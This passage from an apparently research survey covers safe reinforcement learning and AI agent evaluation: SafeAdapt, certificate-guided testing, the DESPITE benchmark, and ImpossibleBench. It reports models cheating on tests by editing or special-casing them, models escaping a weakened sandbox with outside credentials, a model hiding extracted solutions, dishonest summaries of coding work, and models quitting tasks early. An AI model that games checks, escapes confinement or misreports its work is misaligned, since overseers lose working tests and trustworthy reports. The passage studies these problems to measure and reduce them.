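| Ordinary | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a second environment, where the agent had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones, all three methods produced only safe runs on the old task. The other two methods made some unsafe choices there, but only in states that their policies did not reach.

The guarantee covers the old task but not the new one. It applies only to finite models, and the maps in these tests were small. The permitted ranges also may not contain any policy that does well on the new task. On 8-by-8 Frozen Lake maps, SafeAdapt remained safe on the old map but did slightly worse on the new one.

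SafeAdapt also assumes that every state with a dangerous action, meaning one whose next state may be a failure, has a safe action too. The slide violates this assumption. A designer could first compute the unsafe region and count every action that may enter it as dangerous. Anisimov and colleagues mention a similar idea as future work, deriving the labels from a shield.

### Judging behaviour on new tasks

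A policy that is safe on the tasks in its training may still fail on similar ones. Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026), in *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose a test for families of related tasks, such as driving a car past an obstacle to a goal that moves a little further each time. They train a neural network to give each state a number, the certificate value, which should meet four conditions:

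1. It is never negative in a safe state on a demonstration run.
2. It falls by at least a fixed amount ε at each step until the run reaches the goal.
3. It continues to fall from one task in the family to the next.
4. It is negative in every failure state.

If the conditions hold exactly, every demonstration run succeeds. For example, if the value starts at 6 and falls by at least 0.5 per step without becoming negative, the run must reach the goal within 12 steps, and it can't enter a failure state on the way.

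This proof covers only the demonstrations. For a new task, Subramanian and colleagues run the policy and count the steps that violate a condition. In tests with simulated cars and robot arms, policies with fewer violations solved more unseen tasks. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every step after a collision counts as a violation and a run with a collision can't succeed.

The tester has to run the policy on the new tasks anyway, and could count successes instead. The certificate adds information about where a run started to go wrong. The method needs good demonstrations, and its theory assumes each action has only one possible outcome.

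### Plans that work but cause harm

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can infer what a robot must not do. Their benchmark, DESPITE, contains 12,279 planning tasks that involve physical dangers or breaches of privacy and social norms. The model receives the goal, the available actions and relevant facts, such as that a child is near the table, but not the list of dangers. A program checks whether the model's plan reaches the goal and whether it triggers a danger.

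They tested 23 models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro, failed to produce a working plan for only 0.4% of them, but 28.3% of its plans were dangerous. These were the results for three other models that could plan well:

| Model | Working plans that were also safe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.2% |

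To measure caution separately from planning ability, the researchers also checked whether plans that did not work would have avoided the dangers. Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in size went with 26.8 percentage points more working plans, but only 4.5 points more plans that avoided danger.

A better planner can cause more harm. From the 3-billion-parameter Llama model to the 405-billion-parameter one, the share of plans that worked rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger rose only from 41.4% to 52.0%. If the two abilities are independent, as the results suggest, about 25% of the larger model's plans both worked and were dangerous. For the smaller model, this share can't exceed 0.5%, because almost none of its plans worked.

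The models missed dangers to surrounding objects and the environment more often than dangers to people. On the full benchmark, at least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan for 74.1% of the tasks that put objects or the environment at risk, compared with 65.2% of those that put a person at risk. Damage to the surroundings, such as a broken vase, is the kind of side effect that a goal leaves out.

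The 1,044 tasks had proved difficult in other tests, so the rates of danger are probably higher than on the full benchmark. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. On the other hand, irrelevant actions in the task description made the models less safe, and real homes offer many such actions. Actions in DESPITE have deterministic outcomes, so the results do not show how language models handle unavoidable risks.

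### Tasks that cannot be done

An agent given an impossible task should stop and say that it is impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tested whether models do this by altering programming tasks so that the automatic tests contradicted the written specification. For example, a specification might require a function to return 2 while a test expects 3. The models were told to follow the specification, so any model that passed the tests must have cheated.

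Whether the start of such a task is a dead end depends on the goal. If the goal is a correct program that passes the tests, P* is 0. If the goal is only to pass the tests, P* may be 1, because the agent can rewrite them.

On the more realistic of two sets of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote programs that detected a particular test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

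Restricting the agent's actions, much as a shield does, reduced cheating. Hiding the tests almost eliminated it, but the models also did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them avoided most of that loss, though they could still write programs that recognised a test.

Read-only access can also prevent irreversible damage. Zhong and colleagues mention a developer whose coding assistant deleted a test file instead of fixing the program. If there is no backup, the deletion may make the original task impossible to complete. ImpossibleBench does not distinguish recoverable deletions from permanent ones, because it measures cheating and not whether the damage can be undone.

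The models in ImpossibleBench are more than a year old, and Anthropic's recent models break the rules much less often in similar tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the agent. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping from it. The models used files or credentials from outside in these shares of the scenarios:

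| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's outputs also included suspicions of being tested more often than those of earlier models. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, so the improvement may be smaller there than in tests.

Not all models from other developers have improved in the same way. The research group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, had the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model extracted hidden solutions and then tried to hide that it had done so.

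### Making it worthwhile to report failure

In the finite-penalty model, an agent can quit at any time by taking a penalty of D. In most of the ImpossibleBench experiments, the language models couldn't quit and had to continue for a fixed number of turns. Zhong and colleagues then let them end a run by flagging the task for a human. On tasks with contradictory tests, this reduced cheating from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for its o3 model. The effect was much smaller for Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on ordinary tasks fell only slightly.

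An agent may still avoid the option if it gains nothing by using it. Suppose a solution that passes earns 1, an honest report of failure earns r, and a cheat that the grader catches loses L. If the grader catches a share q of all cheats, cheating on an impossible task earns (1 − q) − qL on average. Reporting is therefore better only if

r > (1 − q) − qL.

If r and the penalty L are both 0, cheating is better than an honest report unless the grader catches every cheat. Zhong and colleagues found that language models used as monitors caught 42–65% of cheats on the more realistic tasks. At a 42% detection rate, with r = 0, L must exceed about 1.4 for an honest report to be better.

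A grader can also reward reports of failure too generously. Suppose success earns 1, reporting failure earns r, and an honest attempt incurs a penalty of 0.1 and succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent can still report failure after a failed attempt, trying first earns 0.6 + 0.4r − 0.1 on average. This is less than r when r is above about 0.83, so the agent then does better by reporting failure at once.

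These calculations are valid for an agent that maximises its expected score. Applying them to a language model is only an analogy, because its training may not have made it such an agent. ImpossibleBench shows that an option to stop can reduce cheating, but it does not show that the models were responding to incentives, because it changed the instructions and the available options without retraining the models with different rewards.

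How evaluators score cheating can also distort measurements of ability. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR normally counts runs that break the rules as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours.

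Microsoft's September 2026 draft code of conduct for its own models requires them to fail a task rather than work around the rules. This is a lexicographic order, with the rules first and the task second. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it states a preference but doesn't show how to train a model to follow it.

A model must also describe its work honestly, or a reviewer may never learn that it failed. According to Anthropic figures cited in Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the newer Claude Fable 5.

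Models can also give up too early. HeadTopics' *Claude 5.2の計算回避行動*, a Japanese news item, describes tests by Goodhart Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2 had to do difficult sums without a calculator. In some runs, it had a tool that could have served as a calculator. It almost never used the tool to cheat, but it stopped within three minutes in 12 of those 17 runs, compared with 6 of the 19 runs without such a tool. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time.

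To reward an agent only for correct reports that a task is impossible, a grader has to know whether the task was possible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) proposes checking this with a planner that tries sequences of actions in a simulator, without using the agent's policy or rewards. If the planner finds a way to the goal, the task was possible and the agent was wrong to give up. If it finds none, the task may be impossible, but only a complete search can prove this.
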